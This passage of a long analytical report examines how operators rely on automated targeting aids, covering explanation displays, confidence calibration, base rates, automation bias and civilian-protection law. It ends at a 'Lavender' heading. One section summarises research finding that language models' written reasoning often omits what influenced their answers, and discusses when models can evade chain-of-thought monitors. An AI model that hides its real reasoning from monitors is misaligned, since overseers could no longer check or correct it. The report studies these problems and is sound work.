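An explanation can improve an operator's results without making the operator better at catching the software's mistakes. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. They weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and conditions such as rain change the figures. Software recommends a vehicle and is right 80% of the time. The basic display shows how much weight the software gave each factor. The fuller one adds bar graphs of the software's calculations, marked with the conditions it took into account. If the software has left out the rain, the rain symbol is missing from the graph, so a careful student can find the error.

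Tatasciore and colleagues pooled the results of six experiments that used this task or a very similar one. With the fuller display, people decided faster, reported less workload and were more accurate overall. All of the gain in accuracy came from accepting correct recommendations more often. People were no better at rejecting wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the software.

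In one of these experiments, people accepted 92% of correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. Over 100 missions, 80 of which had a correct recommendation, that is about three more good choices. That gain doesn't help an operator whose job is to stop an attack on the wrong vehicle.

The graphs may encourage agreement because operators don't have to do the arithmetic themselves. An operator with the basic display has to work out some of the answer and might notice the rain while doing so, whereas one with the graphs can look for the shorter bar and move on. That would explain why people with the graphs were faster but no better at catching errors, although Tatasciore and colleagues have not yet tracked where people look.

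A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), also found that transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed, but made people depend more on the automation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested a statement of the software's confidence alongside a fuller display and found that the statement did not improve accuracy.

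### Letting operators choose

Operators who can choose when to see an explanation might read it more carefully and skip it when they are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. Each student completed 150 missions and could choose between the two displays on 50 of them.

Choosing the display did not make students more accurate than having either one fixed. Students asked for the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it appeared at once and didn't clutter the screen. In the second experiment, almost a quarter never asked for it. Students asked more often on missions they thought were difficult, but not significantly more often on missions in the first experiment where a mistake cost more of their bonus payment.

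If operators choose when to see an explanation, they may miss software errors in cases that look easy. A drone operator who is sure that the vehicle on the screen is a truck has no reason to ask why the software also classified it as a truck. The on-demand panel that Vogl and colleagues recommend may therefore be closed just when a pilot needs it.

Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge limits to this result. Neither experiment clearly reproduced the overall advantage that the fuller display had shown in their earlier work, and an optional display is unlikely to help much if the compulsory one doesn't. In the second experiment, the fuller display made no difference in the first 50 missions, but by the last 50 it was helping people tell right recommendations from wrong ones. This suggests that crews should practise reading explanations, and that testing a display on people new to it may underestimate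 its benefit.

### Why the results differ

Differences in what the operator knew that the software didn't could explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Reasons helped most in Mercado and colleagues' study and the first RoboLeader experiment, where people could compare them with a message from a commander. They helped less in the second RoboLeader experiment, where the map already showed most of what people needed. If so, a display should show what information the software used and when it arrived, so that a crew can see what is missing.

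Operators also need time to read an explanation. At four words a second, a 40-word explanation takes ten seconds. The operator vetoing attacks by four drones at once, with 7.5 seconds for each, could not finish reading it even if they ignored the video. Most of the experiments put participants under less time pressure. In the RoboLeader studies, the simulation paused while the participant decided. Tatasciore and colleagues note that, in earlier work, fuller displays did not make up for the accuracy lost under severe time pressure. An operator can study a longer explanation in the debrief, when no decision is pending.

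People also differ in how well they use the extra detail. In the first RoboLeader experiment, people with good spatial skills were better than others at choosing routes when they saw the reason, but lost that advantage when the display also showed how old that information was. In the second, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong proposals.

Most of the participants were students or of student age, and little was at stake for them. Tatasciore and colleagues paid a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars, and Wright and colleagues excluded five people who fell asleep during the sessions. Soldiers deciding whether to fire would presumably be more attentive, but also more frightened and tired, and perhaps under orders to keep up the pace. None of these experiments shows whether the extra attention would outweigh the fear, fatigue and pressure.

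The software in these studies was also wrong much more often than a fielded system should be, in 20% to 38% of cases. Researchers need many errors to get a measurable result in two hours, but such frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, operators may stop reading its explanations long before it makes an error. Tatasciore and colleagues expect people to ask for explanations more often when the software is less reliable.

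### Explanations written by language models

In these experiments, designers either wrote RoboLeader's reasons in advance or drew the graphs directly from the software's calculations. If the rain symbol was missing, the software had left rain out of its calculations. A planning tool built on a language model can instead write its own justification, fluently and at any length. But the model generates the justification in the same way as any other text, and the text may not describe what produced the recommendation.

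Fluent explanations can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with help from a language model. They relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate. Both studies used general questions rather than military ones, but their results fit what Tatasciore and colleagues found with bar graphs.

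A written explanation may also leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of an honest one. Newer models have replaced both of these, and their percentages may differ.

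Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model's written reasoning is more revealing when a task is so difficult that the model has to work through it in text. Planning a route that avoids five radars and leaves enough fuel to get home might be such a task. Labelling a vehicle usually isn't, so a sentence about why the vehicle looks military could be a justification that the model produced after choosing the label.

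Designers could therefore have the tool give checkable evidence for each claim. "The bridge is blocked" is much more useful if it links to the patrol report and shows that the report arrived at 09:40. If ordinary planning software calculated the route, the display can take the reasons from that calculation and use the language model only to phrase them. The phrasing could still mislead the crew, so the original figures should be one click away. Neither measure helps an operator who has only a few seconds, because checking a source takes longer than reading the claim.

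## How should a model's confidence be shown?

Many recognition systems put a confidence score next to each label, such as "truck 92%", because an operator can read a number much faster than an explanation. Labels with this score are sometimes right 92 times out of 100, as a reader would naturally assume, but the way the software calculates the score doesn't guarantee it.

### Where the score comes from

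An image-recognition model calculates a raw value for each label on its list, and a final step converts these values into scores between 0 and 1. During training, the software adjusts the model to give the correct label a higher score. Even after the model labels nearly all the training images correctly, training can reduce its measured error by pushing the correct labels' scores closer to 1. This is one reason scores are often too high.

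In many models, the scores for all the labels have to add up to 100%. If the only labels are "truck", "tank" and "civilian car" and the drone films a combine harvester, the model has to divide that 100% among three wrong labels, and it may well give most of it to "tank".

Whoever sets up the system picks a confidence threshold, and the screen shows only the boxes that score above it. With a threshold of 50%, a vehicle that scored 45% gets no box, so the operator never learns that the software detected it.

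### Measuring calibration

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gives every label a score of 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help an operator decide which labels to check.

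To measure calibration, testers run the model on images whose correct labels they know. They sort the model's labels into groups by score, then compare each group's average score with the share of its labels that were correct. These invented results are for 1,000 labels.

| Average score | Labels in group | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points | 0.5 |
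| 70% | 200 | 62% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| 80% | 300 | 69% | 11 points | 3.3 |
| 95% | 400 | 80% | 15 points | 6.0 |

The expected calibration error is the sum of the last column, 11.4 percentage points. In general:

Expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (labels in group ÷ all labels) × |share correct − average score|

This model is most overconfident in the group of labels that operators are least likely to check. The 400 labels in that group have an average score of 95%, so operators would expect about 20 to be wrong, but 80 are wrong.

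The measure depends on how testers draw the groups, and a developer could bring it close to zero by giving every label the same score, the model's overall accuracy. Scores that are too high and too low can also cancel out within a group. If a group has an average score of 90%, and half its labels are tanks that are always right and half are trucks that are right 80% of the time, the gap is zero.

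Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe two other measures. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and the outcome, counting a correct label as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The developer's trick doesn't bring it to zero. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so it doesn't change if the model inflates all its scores equally. An operator with time to check only the ten most doubtful labels needs a high AUROC, while a commander deciding about one vehicle needs good calibration.

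### How many flags are right?

As with Patriot's missile symbols, a flag is less likely to be right when real targets are rare, even if the software is accurate. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road during a mission and 20 of them are valid targets. If the model flags 90% of the targets and mistakenly flags 5% of the other vehicles, it will flag 18 targets and 49 other vehicles, so about 27% of its flags will be right.

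| | Valid targets | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| **Not flagged** | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. The operator should see this number beside each flag, ideally as "about 1 in 4 flags on this road is right". The 90% figure is the share of targets that the software finds, and it belongs in the briefing, with a reminder that two targets will probably pass without a flag.

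The share of the model's flags that are right would change with the number of valid targets on the road. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were valid targets, 82% of its flags would be right, and if only two were, about 3% would be. In a test where half the vehicles were targets, the figure would be 95%. A confidence score that was well calibrated in that test would be far too high on the road with 20 targets, even if the model worked just as well there.

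Odds make it easier to combine evidence. Before the flag, the odds that a vehicle is a target are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as likely for a target as for another vehicle (90% ÷ 5%), so the odds become 18 to 49. If a second sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, the odds become 324 to 49, which is a probability of 87%. Multiplying by 18 a second time is valid only if the sensors make mistakes independently, as a radar and a camera might but two cameras looking through the same fog would not.

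In practice nobody knows exactly how many targets will use the road. If intelligence staff think there will be between 5 and 50, then between 8% and 49% of the flags will be right, and the crew should hear that range.

Crews may also adjust for the threat without being told to. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported more hostile contacts. They were not significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they mistook slightly more friendly or neutral people for hostile ones. A crew that has heard such a warning could count the threat twice if the display already accounts for it.

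### New places, bad weather and decoys

A model's confidence score can be badly wrong when the model is given a different kind of image. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time, although its confidence score was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had first received images from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle, then images from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, as Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* explains. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. An operator who relied on the score would have been wrong about three times out of four, though Simpson's account is only a brief anecdote about an experimental system.

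Scores can also become too low. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in unfamiliar settings, explains that detectors may become overconfident or underconfident, and that the error can vary with the type and size of object. Developers usually correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the raw values by a constant chosen to make the scores match the detector's accuracy on a set of labelled images. This assumes that the images come from the place where the system will work, but a crew that has just arrived somewhere new probably has none from there.

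*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) measured how weather affects YOLOv8x, an off-the-shelf object detector, using photographs of civilian traffic. The target was to miss no more than 20% of the objects. The detector missed 25% in fog with one threshold for all weather, and 28% to 36% at night with a threshold based on clear days.

Choosing a separate threshold for each condition brought the misses back below 20%. The detector had been finding many of the missed objects but giving them confidence scores too low to display. The separate thresholds also produced more false alarms, between 1.6 and 6.2 per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 per image at night. An operator who spent two seconds on each of 117 false alarms would need almost four minutes for one image.

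Decoys cause a different problem because a good inflatable tank looks like a tank, so the model can give it a high score even if it is well calibrated on real vehicles. More images of real tanks won't help. The crew needs evidence the decoy maker didn't fake, such as engine heat or fresh tracks. The traffic photographs can't show how well the software would handle decoys.

### Can a model recognise unfamiliar inputs?

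Some methods warn the operator when an image is unlike the training data. The software can compare its internal description of the image with those of the training images and flag the image if its description is far from all of them. Developers can also train several models separately and have the system flag images on which they disagree. Either method could flag the desert-trained drone's first pictures of snow. A convincing decoy would probably pass both checks because it is designed to look familiar.

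Results on new data are mixed. Taylor and colleagues review a 2023 detector by Oksuz and colleagues that can reject whole images. On photographs from a different driving dataset, one version missed 58% of the objects, but only 13% of the boxes it drew were wrong. An operator who saw only the boxes would think it was working quite well. In another study they review, recalibrating a detector in fog cut its calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but fog still made it worse at locating objects.

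Taylor and colleagues chose their thresholds using conformal risk control. It picks the highest threshold that keeps the average miss rate on a set of labelled images below a limit, with a safety margin that shrinks as the number of images grows. For a 20% limit, the average miss rate must be 19.2% or lower on 100 labelled images, but 12% or lower on ten. The method then guarantees that, on average, the detector will miss no more than 20% of the objects in new images from the same conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular image or changed conditions.

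The software also needs the current conditions as an input. Taylor and colleagues' weather estimators used only the camera and could not single out fog. A drone crew could enter the weather by hand, but fog can arrive during a flight.

They also propose a setting, λ, for the number of false alarms a user will accept to avoid one miss. The software shows a box if the calibrated probability that it is a real object is at least 1 ÷ (1 + λ). A crew searching a road might accept nine false alarms per avoided miss, so the software would show boxes of at least 10%. For a list of proposed targets, a commander might consider one false alarm as bad as 19 misses, which raises the threshold to 95%. The same vehicle could then appear on the search screen but not on the target list, which is sensible provided the probabilities are right.

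A system can also abstain by displaying "unknown", but operators need to know why it did so. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, separates four problems:

- The evidence is imprecise.
- The evidence may belong to a different object.
- Sources conflict with one another.
- The true identity may not be on the list at all.

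A single percentage would hide these differences, which call for different responses. On the Vincennes, the Mode II reading probably came from another aircraft, so the crew needed to find out which aircraft had sent it, and a clearer signal would not have helped.

### "Somewhat" or "highly" confident

Even a well-calibrated score is useful only if it leads people to better decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) tested this with 131 undergraduates, who each did 200 missions of the vehicle-choosing task. The software's recommendations were right 75% of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to decide, and after each mission they learned whether they and the software had been right.

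Each student did 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one that showed the software's calculations. For 67 students, the software also labelled its confidence as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers told these students that the labels meant a 60% and a 90% chance of being correct, and set the software's accuracy to match. In every 100 missions, the software was "somewhat confident" 50 times and correct in 30 of them, and "highly confident" 50 times and correct in 45.

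| Missions | Correct advice accepted, basic display | Correct advice accepted, fuller display | Wrong advice rejected, basic display | Wrong advice rejected, fuller display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No confidence label** | 85% | 91% | 72% | 73% |
| **With a label, all missions** | 87% | 91% | 72% | 73% |
| **"Somewhat confident" only** | 85% | 89% | 74% | 75% |
| **"Highly confident" only** | 89% | 93% | 62% | 67% |

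The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust, though students did pay attention to them. When recommendations were labelled "highly confident", students accepted more of the correct ones and decided faster, but they also caught fewer of the software's mistakes. When the label was "somewhat confident", they were more sceptical of both correct and incorrect recommendations. These effects roughly cancelled out. Based on the averages, students made about 84 correct decisions per 100 missions without labels and 85 with them.

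Tatasciore and colleagues expected a "somewhat confident" label to lead students to check the fuller display, where they could find the mistake. They found instead that the fuller display helped about as much with the label as without it.

The experiment's design limited how much the labels could help. Even when the software was "somewhat confident", it was right more often than not, so a student with no opinion should always have accepted its advice. The labels could only help students decide when to look more carefully. Students were also already quite good at the task, getting 82% to 84% right in 20 practice missions without the software.

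An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, had a better result. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so the pilots could do well by rejecting it. This suggests that a confidence label is most useful when it changes what the operator should do. However, the pilots also rejected low-confidence advice that was correct.

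The students also got feedback after each mission, so those without labels could learn how often the software was wrong. A drone crew may never find out whether the vehicle they reported was a target, so labels might help more in the field. They could also do more harm, because nobody there has checked that "highly confident" still means 90%. Tatasciore and colleagues warn that the shift towards agreement is a problem when the software is confident only because it lacks some piece of information.

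### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

A simpler option is to tell people beforehand how often the system is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this for a Canadian defence project on combat identification, which means working out whether someone is a friend, an enemy or neither. They simulated an aid similar to the IFF (identification friend or foe) equipment on aircraft. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies.

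If an identification aid gets no reply, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Suppose a patrol meets 60 friendly soldiers, 30 civilians and 10 enemies, and 5% of the friendly soldiers' transponders fail. The aid will show "unknown" for all the civilians and enemies and for three of the friendly soldiers. Only 10 of those 43 people (23%) are enemies, so a soldier who reads "unknown" as "enemy" would be wrong more than three times out of four.

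Wang and colleagues used two quantities from signal detection theory to measure whether people relied on the aid too much or too little. Sensitivity is how well a person tells enemies from friends, and response bias is how ready the person is to shoot when unsure. The best response bias depends on how common enemies are, how much information the aid adds and how bad each kind of mistake is, so the researchers could calculate it and compare it with people's actual bias.

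According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. The more reliable they believed it was, the more they trusted it, and the more they trusted it, the more they relied on it. When told its true reliability, they trusted and relied on it appropriately. In a second experiment, changing how the aid switched on and presented its feedback affected trust but generally not reliance, so asking soldiers whether they trust a new device may reveal little about how they will use it.

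Neyedli and colleagues then tested ways of displaying the aid's reliability. People told friends from enemies better when a symbol faded and broke up as reliability fell. They relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the display separated them. Bryant reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

In later Canadian work, soldiers surrounded by screens looked through a modified rifle sight while a simulated aid drew yellow boxes around some of the targets. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* reports that the researchers told soldiers beforehand how reliable the aid was, usually between 50% and 100%, and whether it was more likely to detect soldiers or civilians. People who knew about this bias identified targets in line with it. Everyone detected targets much better with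 the aid. Jamieson concluded that developers could spend less effort on making an aid perfect and more on explaining how reliable it is.

That is encouraging, but better detection doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong shootings, and the article gives no figures for those. Jamieson's argument also assumes that someone knows the aid's true reliability. The researchers set it themselves in the simulator, but in the field it varies with the weather, the place and the mix of people present. Jamieson says that organisations don't like to reveal reliability figures because the figures are sensitive.

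People may also check a system less when they are told it is good. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the software was before each set of missions. A fuller explanation helped participants use the less reliable software better, but did not stop them from accepting the more reliable version's mistakes.

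### Number, category, range or past results

These studies don't identify one best format, partly because they used different tasks. The examples in this table refer to the road with 20 targets, and the range allows for the small number of flags.

| Format | What the operator sees | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number** | "Target, 27%" | Percentages and likelihood ratios did not improve decisions in experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, where people judged which of two colours of dots was more common. | It looks equally precise whether it rests on ten cases or 10,000. |
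| **Category** | "Doubtful" | Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit. In other studies, alarms with several levels worked better than simple on-off alarms. | People may not know where one category ends and the next begins. |
| **Range** | "Between 18% and 39% of flags like this are right" | None of these experiments tested it. | It takes longer to read, and people may remember only one end. |
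| **Past results** | "18 of the last 67 flags here were right" | Telling people an aid's reliability improved reliance in the Canadian experiments. | Someone has to confirm the results, and a software update makes them out of date. |

The graded alarms may have worked better because people in those experiments were also doing another task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people depend more on a confidence signal because they have less time to check the advice. A drone operator is probably closer to that situation than a student who has 25 seconds and only one task.

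A reasonable design would put a category on the live display and define it by what the operator should do, such as "confirm with a second sensor". Past results and ranges fit better in the briefing, where people have time to ask which flights they come from. Outside the operating envelope, the display should replace the confidence level with a message such as "not tested in snow", because even a low level would imply that someone had measured performance in those conditions.

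A model can show its confidence in a label by giving a set of possible labels, such as "truck or bus". Taylor and colleagues describe Doula and colleagues' system for driving scenes, which replaced long sets with a broader label. This reduced the average set from about six labels to one while aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. A military operator may find "large vehicle" less satisfying than "rocket launcher", but the broader label reflects the model's uncertainty more accurately and gives the analyst a clear question to answer.

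### How well do language models state their own uncertainty?

Planning and intelligence tools built on language models can express confidence in several ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text, a stated figure such as "I am 80% sure", and signs such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated on one of these and badly calibrated on another. Users normally see only the text, without the probabilities behind it.

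The confidence figure a model states is generated text, like its written explanations. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model the wording people use when they feel sure, but not how reliable those people are. It is a position paper in favour of a different kind of model, but a broad survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), also describes research that found stated confidence was too high and based on imitating the training text.

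Small models' stated confidence can be especially uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. A measure based on the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. This matters for military vehicles that may lose their communications link, because they would have to carry their own models, probably small ones.

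Larger models aren't necessarily safe either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that later training to make them helpful in conversation damages that calibration, even when it improves accuracy. This is partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it, so asking a model to check its own assessment is a weak test.

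The stated figures can have some value. Several studies have found them better calibrated than the raw probabilities for models trained to follow instructions. But buyers will struggle to find out how well calibrated they are for a particular model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

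The number is also harder to interpret for a plan. When a classifier labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle go and look, as the US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* points out. Staff can't check "this plan is 85% likely to succeed" in the same way, because they will try only one plan and can't see how the others would have gone. They should ask for confidence in specific claims that they can check, such as "the bridge will carry a 60-tonne vehicle", and record how often claims at each confidence level turn out to be true. After a few hundred claims, they could draw up the same kind of table as for a vehicle classifier.

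How confidence is shown matters more when several models work in a chain. If a retrieval model is overconfident about a wrong grid reference, a planning model may use it as fact, and the confidence in the final plan won't reflect how uncertain the reference was. The person who approves the plan should be able to see the weakest claim it depends on.

### Doubt about whether someone is a civilian

Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar rule for places normally used by civilians, such as homes and schools. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but since 2023 the Pentagon has told commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

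The treaty gives no percentage for doubt, and states disagree about how much doubt makes the rule apply. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it said that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. A programmer who sets a threshold at 90% is therefore making a legal judgment that the treaty leaves to the people planning or deciding on the attack.

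A high confidence score also doesn't establish that a person is a lawful target. A model may correctly label a man as carrying a rifle with 98% confidence, but in many places farmers and shop guards carry rifles. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is also protected, even if the software correctly identifies the uniform. Whether an attack is lawful often depends on what the person is doing and why, which may not be visible in the picture.

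Calibration describes how often a system is right across many cases, but a commander must judge each person individually. If a commander attacked 1,000 people whom a perfectly calibrated system had labelled as fighters with 95% confidence, about 50 of them would not be fighters. The commander can't defend any one of those attacks by saying the system performed as expected. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target, so a high score doesn't excuse them from checking another camera that is already overhead.

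Commanders have always acted on uncertain evidence, and the law doesn't demand certainty. A tested score may be better than a tired analyst's hunch, and it can be part of the evidence, together with what the analysts have seen and what is known about the place. But a score is more useful for raising doubt than for removing it. A low score, a warning that the image is unfamiliar, or a disagreement between sensors gives the crew a concrete reason to wait.

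Some of the most important information never reaches the model that produces the confidence score. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school. Target vetting, the step in US doctrine that checks the underlying intelligence, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone carried it out before the operations against Iran. No-strike lists, which record protected places, can also be out of date. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties* describes how targeting staff could add recent photographs, phone location data and reports from aid workers. Without such information, an image model could correctly label a building as large and concrete with 99% confidence even though a note in another file identifies it as a school.

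## Why do people accept wrong outputs?

People accept wrong outputs largely because checking takes effort and usually confirms that the machine was right. Automation bias leads to omission errors, where the operator misses something because the software didn't flag it, and commission errors, where the operator follows a wrong recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer that watched the instruments and prompted them when something needed attention. When the computer did not flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it gave a wrong prompt, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

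### How a wrong output gets through

Suppose checking a proposed target takes 40 seconds and the software is right 95% of the time. Nineteen checks out of 20 change nothing, and the operator spends an average of more than 13 minutes to catch one mistake, so skipping any single check looks reasonable. The operator has exactly enough time to check 90 proposals an hour. If 180 arrive, the operator must skip half of them or check each one less carefully.

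A good record also makes people check less. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who did three jobs at once while software handled part of the work caught 82% of the software's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. The US Army as a whole showed a similar effect in its confidence in Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War. And a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Software that has been right 200 times in a row could still have an error rate of about 1.5%, which would put about 15 wrong entries on a list of 1,000 targets.

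Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If five people each have a 30% chance of spotting an error and they look at different evidence, all five will miss it about 17% of the time. If they all read the same database entry, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the chance that all five miss one could be close to 70%. Each may also assume that another has checked. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) that two-person crews of professional pilots did no better than pilots flying alone. In a separate experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors when they were personally accountable for accuracy.

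Finally, commanders may order a pace that rules out careful checking. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, and 13,000 within a month. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day, but many people had worked on the list beforehand, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI largely did what its designers intended and that the people using it may be unable to keep up. When commanders set the pace, unchecked targets are partly the result of their decision, and training operators to be more sceptical won't fix that.

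### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) tested how far people defer to AI when the decision is lethal. Participants controlled a simulated armed drone. They briefly saw eight photos marked friend or foe, then had to quickly judge whether individual targets were enemies (The Engineer, *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI*). After each first choice, a robot gave its opinion, and the participant could change their mind before deciding whether to fire.

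In an experiment described in UC Merced's *Study*, a robot gave participants random advice. They knew the advice could be wrong, but not that it was random. Beforehand, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and urged them to treat the exercise as real. When the robot disagreed with them, they changed their answer in most cases. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%.

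Someone who always followed random advice would be right 50% of the time. Someone who followed it in two-thirds of disagreements, whether or not their first answer was right, would still be right about 57% of the time. The published figures are rounded, but that drop is large enough to suggest that people either deferred almost completely or gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

The researchers also varied how human-like the robot was and whether it was physically in the room or on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference, and people trusted the most human-like version only slightly more than the least human-like one. Removing a friendly face from a targeting tool would therefore probably do little to reduce people's trust in it.

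The experiment exaggerates the problem in some ways. The participants were not drone crews, they could no longer see the photos when the robot spoke, and nobody told them whether their final choices were correct, so they could not check the advice or learn that it was worthless. Deferring can also be sensible when you don't know how good an adviser is. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and an aid 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 100 friend-or-foe decisions they will disagree on about 34, and the aid will be right in 27 of those, so deferring to it will usually improve the result. The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was better than they were.

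### Knowing a little about AI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn compared participants' reliance on the suggestion with their knowledge and experience of AI.

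People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI and whether the adviser's description made it sound competent also mattered.

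If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course could leave operators more credulous than no course at all. That would be a problem for armed forces, which tend to teach new systems in days or hours. But Horowitz and Kahn didn't randomly assign how much participants knew about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways too. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, where wrong answers harmed nobody.

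Newer studies still don't show how readily soldiers accept wrong advice. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) included researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, but the 295 participants in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* judged whether faces were real or AI-generated, according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*. Vogl and colleagues tested Army aviators in 2026, but their experiment was about handing jobs back and forth, not resisting wrong advice. Expertise might protect soldiers from accepting wrong outputs, but it doesn't always protect doctors. Matthew Lungren of Stanford told Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019) that physicians in one study sometimes followed an AI model that was clearly wrong.

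### Rejecting good advice

People can also become too reluctant to use a machine after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They were less forgiving of the algorithm's mistakes than of a person's.

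A drone crew that has watched the software label a haystack as a tank may turn off the labels for the rest of the week and miss a real tank that the software had found. The extra information in the second RoboLeader experiment similarly made people more willing to reject good proposals. A warning to "be careful with the AI" could easily have the same effect.

### Lavender

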